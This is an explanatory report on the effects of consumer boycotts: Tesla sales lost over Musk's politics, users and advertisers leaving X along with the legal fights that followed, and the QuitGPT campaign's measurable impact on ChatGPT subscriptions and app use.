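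Researchers usually make this kind of comparison with a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in another and assumes that the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. That assumption failed here. Before October 2022, Tesla's sales had been growing faster in Democratic counties than in Republican ones, perhaps because Democrats cared more about the environment. Afterwards the pattern reversed, so the researchers could tell that something had changed, but they couldn't yet estimate how much Tesla had lost as a result.

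They dealt with this in two ways. The first was to assume that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line. Before October 2022 the gap between a wholly Democratic county and a wholly Republican one had been widening by 0.147 Teslas a month per 10,000 vehicles. After that it narrowed by 0.048 a month. The trend therefore shifted by 0.195 a month, and for any particular county the estimated loss in a given month is

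0.195 × months since October 2022 × Democratic share of the vote

In a county where 60% voted Democratic, that comes to about 3.5 fewer Teslas per 10,000 vehicles in April 2025 (0.195 × 30 × 0.6). The same calculation for other electric cars and hybrids gave a gain of 0.191 a month, nearly equal to Tesla's loss of 0.195. People who decided against a Tesla seem to have bought another electric or hybrid car instead.

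The second method compared Tesla with those other cars as well as comparing counties with each other. If Democrats were simply becoming keener on electric cars, that should have helped Tesla and its rivals alike, so subtracting one from the other removes the effect. The researchers then had to assume only that Tesla's sales relative to its rivals' would have followed the same path in both kinds of county, rather than Tesla's sales alone. That assumption fitted the data from before October 2022 fairly well, especially in the final year of that period.

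An invented example shows how the subtraction works. Suppose everyone in Blue County votes Democratic and everyone in Red County votes Republican, and monthly registrations per 10,000 vehicles change like this:

| Invented figures | Teslas before | Teslas after | Other electric and hybrid cars before | Other electric and hybrid cars after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue County | 10 | 8 | 20 | 31 |
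| Red County | 4 | 5 | 10 | 14 |

Tesla's sales fell by 2 in Blue County and rose by 1 in Red County, a difference of 3. Its rivals' sales rose by 11 in Blue County and by 4 in Red County, a difference of 7. Tesla's change in sales relative to its rivals was therefore 10 worse in Blue County than in Red County. But each buyer who switched counts twice, as a sale Tesla lost and as a sale a rival gained, so Tesla lost half that number, or 5 sales. Without Musk's politics, Blue County would have bought 13 Teslas instead of 8. Comparing only Tesla's sales would have put the loss at 3, because it would have missed the growing demand for electric cars in general.

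The researchers made this kind of calculation for every county and month after October 2022 and added up the results:

| Estimate for October 2022 to April 2025 | Straight-line method | Comparison with rival cars |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas not sold because of Musk's politics | 1.02 million | 1.26 million |
| How much higher Tesla's sales would have been | 67% | 83% |
| Increase in sales of other electric and hybrid cars | 17% | 22% |

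The middle row means that Tesla lost 40% to 45% of the sales it would otherwise have made, since it sold about 1.5 million cars in the United States in that time instead of 2.5 to 2.8 million. The effect grew over time. The researchers estimate that by the first quarter of 2025, Tesla's sales would have been about 150% higher without it, which means that Tesla was selling two cars for every five it could have sold.

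### Whether something other than Musk explains the gap

Tesla's ageing models are not a good explanation by themselves. Sales levelled off for all of them, including the newer Model Y, and the cars would look equally dated in Democratic and Republican suburbs. The calculation also removes anything that changed sales by the same amount across a whole state in a given month.

Competition is a more serious problem, because it may have cost Tesla more sales in some counties than in others. Suppose better rival cars took half of Tesla's sales in both invented counties. Blue County would go from 10 Teslas to 5, and Red County from 4 to 2. Blue County would have lost 3 more sales than Red County, and the method would count those 3 as a reaction to Musk even though politics had nothing to do with them. Comparing Tesla with its rivals doesn't help, because the rivals would have gained most where Tesla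 lost most.

Some of the results count against that explanation, though. If rivals had been taking business from Tesla everywhere, its growth in strongly Republican counties should have slowed too, but Gillingham and colleagues saw no break in the trend there. Tesla's decline relative to rivals also seems to have sped up in the last months of 2024, when Musk was campaigning with Trump. In California, the buyers Tesla lost don't appear to have moved to other electric cars or plug-in hybrids, whose sales followed the same trend as before, and probably bought conventional hybrids instead. That would be surprising if new electric models had drawn them away, although the researchers had much less data for one state.

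They also had to assume that Musk's politics made no difference to Republicans. A buycott by Trump's supporters could have made up for part of the loss, as happened at Goya, but there doesn't seem to have been one at Tesla. In a YouGov poll from March 2025, 3% of Republican voters said Musk was a reason to own or consider a Tesla, and 7% said he was a reason not to. Among Democratic voters, 71% said he put them off. Depending on how one reads those answers, the estimate of lost sales is between 8% too low and 5% too high. Republicans came to like Musk much more but still didn't buy his cars, probably because most of them weren't interested in an electric car to begin with.

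It is more certain that Tesla lost sales than how many it lost. The straight-line method assumes that Democrats' preference for Teslas would have kept growing at the same pace for two and a half years, and the researchers say this assumption becomes more doubtful over longer periods. Tesla would also have had to build another 400,000 to 500,000 cars a year for the American market. If it couldn't, it would have raised prices and sold fewer cars. Even half the estimated loss would be many times larger than Uber's.

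The estimate measures how buyers reacted to Musk's politics, not what organised protest achieved. Tesla Takedown existed for only about three of the 30 months it covers, and the effect was already large when the campaign began. Most of the people counted had never joined a campaign. They bought a different car because they had come to dislike Musk, so they were not joining a political boycott in the strict sense. The protests may have encouraged more people to do the same, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the publicity Musk was already getting for cutting federal agencies.

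With that qualification, the sceptics' expectation that customers soon come back fits Tesla poorly, because buyers stayed away in growing numbers for two and a half years. Staying away was easier because people rarely buy cars. Someone who chose a hybrid in 2023 didn't have to decide again the next month, as a ChatGPT subscriber does.

### Why Musk left the government

Musk left DOGE at the end of May 2025, four months after Trump's inauguration. The protesters had objected most to his work there, so his departure counts as a concession. It is much less clear whether they or Tesla's customers caused it.

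The simplest explanation for the date is a legal limit. Musk was a special government employee, a temporary status meant for people who work no more than 130 days in any 365. If every day from the inauguration on 20 January is counted, the 130th was 29 May. Even if Tesla had been selling well, he would have had to leave at about that time or take a different kind of post.

The timing of Tesla's results suggests that the company's troubles did influence Musk. On 22 April Tesla reported that its first-quarter profit had fallen by 71% from a year earlier, and the same day Musk told investors that he would spend far less time on DOGE from May. Investors had been asking for that, and he may well have been trying to calm them. But he also knew that the 130-day limit would require him to cut back his government work anyway, and he might sensibly have chosen to announce it on the day he had to present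 bad results.

Musk also quarrelled with Trump, but this is unlikely to have been the main reason he left his post. ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) says the two men fell out while Musk was leaving. The worst of the quarrel came in June, after he had gone. Republican politicians may have been happy to see him go because he had put a great deal of money into a Wisconsin Supreme Court race that spring and his side had lost.

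Musk probably left when he did because of the legal limit, and the lost sales may have made him more willing to go. He does not seem to have been trying to win back Democratic car buyers that summer. In July 2025, angry about Trump's tax and spending law, he announced that he would found his own party, the America Party, which was likely to keep customers thinking about his politics.

The same law ended the federal tax credit for buyers of electric cars at the end of September. Musk had helped elect this government, yet it removed a subsidy that helped sell his cars, so being close to the government was a less reliable commercial advantage than sceptics suppose.

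### The promise to spend less

Musk also said in May 2025 that he would do "a lot less" political spending, because he had done enough. No legal limit explains that remark. If he had kept to it, it would have been a second concession, perhaps a more important one. But he added that he would spend again if he saw a reason to (Mesa, 2026, *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*).

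In January 2026 Elon Musk gave $10 million to a super PAC supporting a Republican Senate candidate in Kentucky. His largest donations came after July. He gave $158 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Republican Senate candidates, and by the middle of October his America PAC had received $216 million. About $200 million of his money went towards Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas.

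Counts of Musk's total donations differ. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) cites Bloomberg's figure from the December filings, while Porter's *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed* (2026) cites CNBC's figure of $515 million. State-level donations seem to account for the difference. The federal filings showed $445.6 million up to mid-October, and another $40.9 million followed, which makes $486 million. The New York Times had counted $474 million by early November, including donations from state filings, according to Stanciuc's *‘I’ve done enough’* (2026). Adding the same $40.9 million gives $515 million. America PAC returned $20 million to Musk after the election. By either count, he spent well over one and a half times the $290 million he had put into the 2024 campaign.

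Most of Musk's election spending achieved very little. Republicans lost both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Paxton lost in Texas. At a New York Times conference two weeks later, Musk said he felt "pretty foolish" about spending so much for so little result, and that with hindsight he would have spent less. He also said "I'm not MAGA", meaning he did not follow the Republican Party blindly. According to Commander (2026), in *Elon Musk Says "I’m not MAGA" following devastating GOP midterm losses*, he had wanted to prevent Democrats from gaining overwhelming control of the government.

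Musk's remark at the conference was about an election he had lost, not car sales, so it was not a late success for the Tesla protests. Barrow (2026), in *Elon Musk backs away from Trump's MAGA brand*, places him among several technology executives who were trying to change their image before Democrats took over Congress. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, was telling reporters that he had been a Democrat all his life. The remark also doesn't show that Musk's political conduct had changed, and he had already broken one promise to spend less on politics.

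Musk appeared on stage with Trump in 2024, but in 2026 he kept a lower profile and mostly gave money. He may have been concerned about Tesla's customers, or Republican candidates may not have wanted him at their rallies. Democrats still campaigned against him, especially in Texas.

### Tesla's sales up to late 2026

Tesla's sales fell worldwide in 2024 and again in 2025, but by the autumn of 2026 they were recovering:

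| Quarter | Cars delivered worldwide |
|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 497,099 |
| January to March 2026 | 358,023 |
| April to June 2026 | 480,126 |
| July to September 2026 | 486,532 |

Tesla set its record for quarterly deliveries while Americans could still claim the tax credit for electric cars. The figures that Tesla (2026) published for the following spring were much lower, but deliveries recovered over the second and third quarters to within about 2% of the record. Reuters calculated in *Tesla quarterly deliveries beat as Europe demand recovers* (2026) that Tesla needed another 311,448 deliveries by the end of December to avoid a third year of decline, which implies that it delivered about 1.64 million cars in 2025. Analysts expected 1.82 million in 2026, 11% more than in 2025.

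Much of the recovery came from Europe, where Musk's politics had contributed to a slump the year before. Registrations in the European Union rose by about two-thirds in the first eight months of 2026, and the Model Y became the best-selling car in France. The rise was from a low base, and a company that loses 40% of its sales has to grow by two-thirds to get back to where it was. Still, Europeans were buying Teslas again in a year when Musk was giving record sums to Republicans, so he had won them back without doing what his critics wanted. Sceptics of boycotts expect buyers to return in this way, though sooner than they did here.

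Demand in the United States is harder to interpret. Fox Business' *Tesla posts stronger-than-expected quarterly deliveries* (2026) reports that it was weaker there, as it was in China. However, the loss of the tax credit had raised the price of a Tesla for Democrats and Republicans alike. The Yale data end in April 2025, so they can't show whether Democrats have started to return to Tesla.

### How Musk could absorb the losses

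Tesla Takedown depended on lower car sales reducing Tesla's share price, and therefore Musk's wealth and influence. Sales fell, but the other effects did not follow.

Tesla's share price depended less on car sales than the protesters thought. Investors valued the company at about $1.4 trillion in October 2026, mostly because they expected it to make money from driverless taxis and humanoid robots. When Tesla announced its record quarter in October 2025, its shares fell. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Investors Look Past a Record Quarter of Vehicle Deliveries* (2025) took this as a sign that investors had become detached from the car business. The shares then lost more than a fifth of their value over the first nine months of 2026, while sales were picking up. Galloway's reasoning about missing customers therefore doesn't apply to Tesla, whose investors weren't paying mainly for growth in car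 sales.

Musk also had another fortune in his rocket company, SpaceX, which Tesla boycotters couldn't hurt because it doesn't sell cars and the government is one of its main customers. In October 2026 Forbes estimated that he was worth more than $1 trillion, so the campaign had failed in its aim of making him poorer. His midterm donations came to about 0.05% of that, equivalent to someone with $200,000 in savings donating about $100. Even if the protesters had halved his wealth, he could easily have given the same amount.

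An ordinary chief executive who cost the company 40% of its American sales would risk being dismissed. Musk owns a minority of Tesla's shares, but he is the largest shareholder, and many of the others believe that its robots and driverless taxis depend on him. Shareholders had borne most of the cost of his politics, but in November 2025, after the worst of the protests, more than three-quarters of the votes they cast were for a pay plan that could bring him up to $1 trillion in shares if Tesla met a series of targets. Kalanick also had a great deal of power over Uber, and he still made a concession. But he needed his engineers and drivers to stay, and all of his business was in that one company.

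Musk also had much more to gain from politics than Kalanick did. Rogelberg (2026), in *'He basically gets to steer a political party'*, reports that Musk was hoping to merge SpaceX with Tesla, and that Democrats had signalled they would examine the plan closely. Alex Keena, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, told her that donors on this scale influence what a party talks about even when its candidates lose. If Keena is right, Musk could lose a million car sales, donate half a billion dollars, and still think it worth keeping his place in the Republican Party. The Democrats who take over Congress in January can order him to hand over documents and testify, which Tesla's customers could never do.

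## X after 2022: departing users, departing advertisers and the legal response

Most people who tried a rival to X also kept using X because the people they talked to were still there. Advertisers had no such ties, and their departure cost the company about half its advertising revenue.

Musk's company xAI took over X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, so X now belongs to SpaceX. Musk has controlled the site since he bought it, when it was called Twitter, and his critics still had to persuade him after each change of owner.

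### Mastodon in 2022

The first alternative was Mastodon, a network of separately run servers that no single company owns. More than a million people went there because of Musk, according to a 2023 Guardian report cited in *The Rise of Bluesky* (2025).

Many of the Twitter users who joined Mastodon stayed active there for a while, but hardly any left Twitter. *Drivers of social influence in the Twitter migration to Mastodon* (2023) found that 69% of the people who had moved were still active on Mastodon after one month, 55% after three and 45% after six. Only 2.26% of the users studied in *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023) had deleted their Twitter accounts. People can stop posting without deleting their accounts, but *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) found that 99% of the roughly 2,000 people it studied tweeted in the 30 days after they joined Mastodon, slightly more than in the 30 days before.

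Research suggests that Twitter users who tried Mastodon mostly drifted back to Twitter. *Exploring Platform Migration Patterns between Twitter and Mastodon* (2023) found that people who had tried both sites tended to shift their attention towards Twitter. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (2024) found that most of the academics it studied didn't keep posting on Mastodon, and most returned to Twitter. Academics with a long history on Twitter were more likely to give up on Mastodon, while those who had joined a server for their own field were more likely to stay.

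Studies of people leaving Twitter usually find them through the Mastodon addresses they posted there, so the counts leave out anyone who deleted an account without announcing it. The true number who left is probably somewhat higher.

### Bluesky after the 2024 election

Bluesky, which began as a project inside Twitter and looks much like it, grew from 3 million users at its public launch in February 2024 to 25.9 million by December, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026). Many joined after the November election, but some people came for reasons other than Musk's support for Trump. *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (2025) also links the growth to Brazil's temporary ban on X, and to X's decision to let people see posts by users who had blocked them. Brazilians who joined during the ban weren't boycotting X, because they couldn't legally use it.

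Bluesky has kept adding accounts since then, but fewer people use it:

| Bluesky | Late 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | 25.9 million | 46 million |
| Monthly users of the mobile app | 22.1 million | 10.7 million |

*Bluesky lost half its active users* (Lagidze, 2026) takes its app figures from the analytics firm Similarweb. They are averages for the last quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and they leave out people who use Bluesky in a browser. Counts from the network itself also suggest a decline. On an average day in December 2024, 2.4 million accounts were active. *Bluesky this week* (bskycheck, 2026) counted 2.7 million in the whole week of 9 to 15 November 2026. The two counts may define "active" differently, but if use had held steady, the weekly total should be well above the daily one.

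People who stopped using Bluesky didn't necessarily go back to X. Rojas's *A decentralized rival gained 10 million users in two months* (2026) reports that Threads, a similar network owned by Meta, had more than 147 million daily users by October 2026. KampaignLab's *Bluesky, Threads, and the Open Social Web* (2026), a marketing blog post, puts Threads ahead of X in daily use on phones. If that is right, X's app has fewer than 147 million daily users, though still many times Bluesky's 3 million. Meta gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration, so many people who chose Threads were probably looking for a more pleasant site rather than avoiding companies close to the president.

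Several technology writers returned to X in 2026. Birchler (2026), in *Why does this chart just go down?*, quotes the writer M.G. Siegler, who thinks the mood changed but X's usage and business did not surge. Siegler says two of the returning writers, Federico Viticci and Casey Newton, would prefer not to use X but felt their businesses required it.

### Why a social network is hard to leave

Viticci and Newton needed X because their readers were there. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. This makes boycotts harder, because a thousand friends might all prefer to be on Bluesky together, yet each would be worse off leaving X first.

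When people who join Bluesky keep posting on X, their followers have less reason to leave X. If someone follows 100 people on X and 30 of them move to Bluesky entirely, that person can read 70 people on X and 30 on Bluesky. If the 30 post on both sites, as nearly everyone in the *Straddling* sample did, Bluesky still has 30 but X keeps all 100. A chatbot, by contrast, works just as well for someone whose friends all use a different one.

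Network effects can also help a rival once a group begins to move. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) studied academics who went from X to Bluesky and found that they moved mainly by simple contagion, in which each contact who leaves makes a person somewhat more likely to leave too, rather than complex contagion, in which people wait until several contacts have gone. Each additional 10 percentage points of their available X contacts that academics followed on their first day on Bluesky went with 12.6% more active days and a 16% longer stay. The study doesn't prove that finding old contacts made people stay, because keen users may do both. But it suggests that a campaign against a social network should try to move whole groups at once. Bluesky's "starter packs", which are ready-made lists of accounts to follow, help people do this.

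### The advertisers' departure

X makes money from its users mostly by showing them advertisements. In 2021, its last full year as a listed company, Twitter earned about $4.5 billion from advertising, roughly nine-tenths of its revenue. It ended the year with 217 million daily users, so advertising brought in about $21 per user that year. An advertiser that spent $10 million a year therefore brought in as much revenue as about 480,000 daily users.

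Unlike losing a user, losing an advertiser can also lower the prices other advertisers pay, because X sells much of its ad space by auction and fewer bidders means less competition. A few big companies do much of the buying, so campaigners have far fewer people to persuade than in a user boycott.

Civil-rights groups called for an advertising boycott in November 2022, days after Musk took over. X later claimed in court that at least 18 members of one advertisers' alliance had stopped advertising by the end of 2022 and that dozens had cut back, according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*. In July 2023 Musk said advertising revenue had fallen by about half. More advertisers, including Apple, Disney and IBM, paused their spending in November 2023 after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post and Media Matters, a progressive nonprofit that monitors conservative media, reported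 that their advertisements had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts.

X seems to have recovered only a little of its lost advertising revenue. In March 2025 the research firm Emarketer forecast that this revenue would rise by 16.5% that year to $2.26 billion. That would be the first increase since 2021, but the total would still be only half of what Twitter earned in that year. Emarketer thought some advertisers were buying space partly to avoid legal trouble with Musk, so the increase doesn't show that they had forgiven him.

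How much of this was a political boycott is debatable. Engadget's *Judge tosses out X's advertiser boycott lawsuit* attributes the withdrawal to X's lax moderation of hate speech. A company can object to hate speech on principle, but it can also worry that customers will see its ads next to hateful posts, which makes X a worse product for advertisers. The civil-rights groups had a political aim, but many of the companies that did as they asked may have acted for commercial reasons.

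### Whether X did what its critics asked

The groups wanted Musk to maintain moderation, but he reduced it while advertisers were leaving. In November 2022 he restored banned accounts, including Trump's, and the company stopped enforcing its rules against COVID-19 misinformation. In December it dissolved the council of outside groups that had advised it on safety. Musk had promised a new council to decide on moderation but never set one up. At a conference in November 2023, he swore at the advertisers who had left and told them not to advertise. By summer 2024 he was using his account, the most followed on the site, to campaign for Trump.

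X gave advertisers more control over which posts their ads appeared beside. This addressed their commercial concern but didn't remove the posts, so it doesn't count as a concession. Losing half its advertising revenue hurt X far more than DeleteUber hurt Uber, but X had no outside shareholders who could overrule Musk, and he could afford the losses.

### The lawsuit against the advertisers

X and Musk's political allies attacked the boycott. Their main target was the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade body, had set up GARM in 2019 to write common standards for keeping advertisements away from harmful content. In July 2024 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee accused GARM of coordinating efforts to defund media it disliked. Weeks later X sued the WFA and several of its members under antitrust law, which forbids businesses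 to make agreements that restrain trade. The defendants eventually included Mars, Nestlé, CVS, Shell and Lego.

The WFA closed GARM within days, saying the allegations had "significantly drained its resources and finances". No judge ruled on X's claims until 19 months later, when Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case on 26 March 2026. Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that defended Tyson Foods, quotes her as writing that X's complaint came down to the fact that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X". She reasoned that even if the companies had acted together, they hadn't tried to help one of X's rivals take over the market or to stop anyone else from advertising on X. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026) adds that lost revenue and lower prices were not enough by themselves to support X's claims.

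X appealed the dismissal. In July 2026 it settled with the WFA, which promised never to revive GARM or create anything similar (Claims Journal, *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute*, 2026). The Justice Department then backed X's appeal against ten of the advertisers (MediaPost, *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*, 2026). In the autumn, the advertisers asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal (Law360, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*), and the case remains open.

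X has a respectable argument on appeal. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, points out that buyers who band together to get better terms harm the seller directly, whether or not a rival gains. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* summarises a brief for neither side, which argues that Boyle treated two separate questions as one. The institute thinks X described the right kind of injury but that a court must still ask whether the boycott reduced competition, so X could win on the first question and still lose the case.

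### The orders against advertising agencies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, targeted the agencies that buy advertising space for big companies. In June 2025 it approved a $13.5 billion merger between two of them, Omnicom and Interpublic, on the condition that the merged firm would not steer clients' money away from publishers because of the publishers' political views. FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) includes a statement by its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who argued that agencies acting together avoid the losses each would face if it refused to deal alone. An agency that shuns a popular site by itself may lose clients to one that doesn't, but if all the big agencies shun it, clients can't switch to another big agency that buys space there.

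The final order, approved that September, also covers judgements about whether a publisher's news reporting is true, according to MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions*. By the summer of 2026 the other four of the six largest agencies had accepted similar orders. UPI notes that three of them, Dentsu, Publicis and WPP, admitted no wrongdoing.

An advertiser can still refuse to buy space on X for political reasons and tell its agency so. But under the FTC's *[Proposed] Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction* (2026), which a court has since approved, the agency Havas may not suggest a list of sites to avoid on political grounds or offer one client's list to another. Havas must also report to the FTC how often each publisher appears on clients' political lists. Each company therefore has to decide by itself whether to leave X, and some may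 prefer not to add to a count that goes to the government.

### What the law means for consumers

X's lawsuit concerns an alleged agreement among businesses, and the FTC's orders bind only the advertising agencies, so neither stops an individual from leaving X or cancelling ChatGPT. In 1982, the Supreme Court held in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* that the Constitution protects peaceful political boycotts by ordinary citizens. The case arose after Black residents of a Mississippi county refused to shop at white-owned businesses. The legal commentator Walter Olson told Ars Technica, in *Is it illegal to not buy ads on X?*, that courts have been "extremely protective" of ideological boycotts.

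People who organise or publicise a boycott are more exposed to legal action, as Media Matters found. X sued it in November 2023, the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri investigated it, and the FTC opened an investigation in May 2025, according to Reason (2025). Cato Institute's *Judge Tosses Musk's Antitrust Suit Against Departing X Advertisers* recounts that courts blocked the two state investigations, partly because they found signs of retaliation, and that a district court also ruled against the FTC. Media Matters has mostly won, but it has had to pay for years of litigation, which an informal group like QuitGPT could struggle to afford.

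Companies that buy ChatGPT for their staff would face the most legal risk if they agreed with one another to cancel over OpenAI's politics. Judge Boyle's reasoning would protect them, but the Justice Department is asking the appeals court to revive the case she dismissed. A company that canceled on its own would face little antitrust risk.

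## How many people left ChatGPT, and for how long

QuitGPT's organisers claim about 200,000 cancelled subscriptions, or 0.4% of the consumer subscribers ChatGPT had when OpenAI signed the Pentagon deal. The number is small even though a boycott of ChatGPT should have been easier to start than one of X, because ChatGPT's users had no followers to lose by leaving. Americans uninstalled the app at about three times the usual rate in early and mid-March, but its worldwide audience kept growing and was a third larger by the end of the year.

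### What the campaign counts

In February 2026, TechRadar reported that more than 17,000 people had signed up for the campaign, by the organisers' count, and Futurism reported that the boycott had over 700,000 supporters. Both figures can be right, because an early copy of QuitGPT's site counted people as having "taken action" if they had joined there or shared the campaign on social media. If the two figures date from about the same time, only about one supporter in 40 had signed up.

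QuitGPT's total grew quickly after the Pentagon deal. In early March, the television station FOX 4 reported it as 2.5 million people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott. By June the site claimed four million, and the organisers told Psst.org four and a half million. The definition had also become looser. According to Tom's Guide, the June total drew on signatures, share counts and "credible app usage data". It could therefore count the same person three times for signing, sharing and deleting the app, and might include people who deleted it for unrelated reasons, such as freeing up space on a phone.

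Several news sites reported these totals as departures. GameRevolution's *ChatGPT Loses 1.5 Million Users Amid Pentagon Deal* reported an early-March total as cancelled subscriptions, and The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* said that 2.5 million users had "already left". TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* traced the 2.5 million figure to the campaign's own wording, which made a weaker claim. Even the introduction to *Raving Against the Machine* says the campaign got over four million people to cancel subscriptions, about 20 times what the organisers claim in the interview that follows.

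### What a 295% rise in uninstalls means

The best evidence that people left ChatGPT comes from Sensor Tower, a research firm that estimates how many people download, use and remove apps. In the firm's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, Lee (2026) reported that American uninstalls rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. If 100 people had removed the app on Friday, 395 would have removed it on Saturday. The figure doesn't measure what share of users left.

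The published rises use different starting points, but each can be put on a scale where the starting point is 100:

| Figure | Compared with | Index |
|---|---|---|
| US uninstalls on 28 February, up 295% | The day before | 395 |
| Average daily uninstalls, 28 February to 3 March, up 200% | The previous 30 days | 300 |
| US uninstalls in the week of 9–15 March, up roughly 200% | The app's average | About 300 |
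| The organisers' claim of "almost 600%" after the deal | Not stated | Almost 700 |

The organisers' number is far higher than any of Sensor Tower's. The organisers may have taken it from another firm or compared a busy day with a very quiet one, but it is hard to give the number much weight without a source.

The four-day average is a better guide than the Saturday jump because uninstalls vary a lot from day to day. Lee says they had risen by an average of 9% a day over the previous month. Growth of 9% every day would have made them 13 times as high by the end of the month, but ordinary ups and downs can produce the same average. For example, a 50% rise followed by a fall of a third leaves the number where it began, even though the two changes average about +8%.

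The third row comes from *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), a later Sensor Tower analysis. It found that weekly uninstalls peaked more than a week after the deal, so the reaction was not limited to the first weekend.

By April, though, much of the surge had passed. The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* reports that uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April. An app with more users will normally have more uninstalls, and ChatGPT's monthly users had grown by 78% in the year to April. If both figures cover the same countries, uninstalls per user in April were about 30% higher than a year earlier (2.32 ÷ 1.78 = 1.30). User growth in March was probably between January's 168% and April's 78%, which would make uninstalls per user that month two to three times as high as a year earlier.

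These numbers don't show how many people uninstalled the app, because Sensor Tower published only the changes. Uninstalling also doesn't necessarily mean leaving ChatGPT, since people can delete the app and keep using the website. Deleting the app doesn't stop a paid subscription, and a subscriber can cancel but keep using the free version in the app.

### How much of the fall in use was the weekend

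ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were down only 2% compared with the previous week, which suggests that people did not leave in large numbers. Lee reports a larger drop from Friday, of 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, or about 17% in total. But use normally falls at the weekend because many people use ChatGPT for work or school.

Lee dates that comparison to 23 February, which was a Monday. If the date is right, a Sunday after the deal was almost as busy as an ordinary Monday, so the 2% probably overstates the loss. The date is also a reason to doubt a larger figure, a 17% fall in American visits to ChatGPT's website, since visits could fall that much between a Monday and a Sunday in an ordinary week.

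New US downloads also fell, by about 6% between Thursday and Sunday. They rose 14% on Friday, then fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose 3% on Monday 2 March.

One-star reviews of the ChatGPT app rose 775% on the Saturday, and users posted more than 5,000 on the Monday. These reviews are better evidence of anger than of people leaving, since anyone can post a bad review and keep using the app.

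### Claude's gains and ChatGPT's losses

Claude's American downloads doubled in two days, rising 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday. According to Huang, they exceeded ChatGPT's from 1 to 5 March, and ChatGPT has led every day since, though by much less than before. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* presented the surge as a sign that consumers were siding with Anthropic.

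Many of Claude's new users probably came from ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so Claude could grow a lot without ChatGPT losing much of its audience. If 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users had started using Claude, Claude's mobile audience would have grown by 60%. Those users could also have kept using ChatGPT, since Fortune (2026) reports that one in five people who use AI apps uses more than one.

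Claude was also becoming popular before the Pentagon deal. According to Lee, it was 124th in Apple's American app rankings on 28 January. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, says it was 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, which mocked the plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and in the top 10 afterwards. However, Lee's figures suggest it was still outside the top 20 on 22 February. The deal would account for less of the rise to first in the last week if Claude started from 10th than if it started from somewhere in the 20s.

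Paid subscriptions to Claude followed a similar course. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* uses card payments by about 28 million American consumers to show that Claude's subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026. The steepest rise ran from late January through February, mostly before OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Anthropic's own dispute with the Pentagon was in the news for part of that time, but Anthropic had also released new paid tools for programming and office work.

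### How many subscribers cancelled

OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and over nine million paying business users at the end of February, according to Search Engine Land. If the organisers' estimate of 200,000 cancellations is right, the boycott led about 0.4% of consumer subscribers to cancel, close to the 0.5% of Uber's users who deleted their accounts in 2017. If nearly all of those who cancelled were American, the share of American subscribers who cancelled would be several times higher, but OpenAI hasn't said how many of its subscribers live in the United States.

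The organisers haven't explained how they arrived at 200,000. Tom's Guide noted in early March that it was hard to tell how widespread cancellations were, and that the people posting about them on Reddit might be a vocal minority.

Outside the campaign, the most useful evidence comes from receipts. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* follows Americans who let the research firm see their emailed receipts. It took people who were paying for ChatGPT on 31 December 2025 and checked whether they were still paying on 30 June 2026, a period that includes the launch of QuitGPT and the Pentagon deal:

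| Paying for in December | People in the sample | Still paying for ChatGPT in June |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT but not Claude | 40,857 | 80.4% |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 2,439 | 72.5% |

About a fifth of subscribers stopped paying within six months. If the same were true worldwide, about 10 million of OpenAI's 50 million consumer subscribers would have left, and the 200,000 people the organisers claim would be 2% of them. Because people also cancel when they have finished a course, want to save money or prefer another product, a boycott of this size would be very hard to detect in the total number of cancellations.

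YipitData may also have undercounted the people who left, because it treated anyone who subscribed directly through OpenAI as still paying for up to 400 days unless it saw a cancellation. Without the same figures for the second half of 2025, nobody can tell whether losing a fifth of subscribers in six months was unusual.

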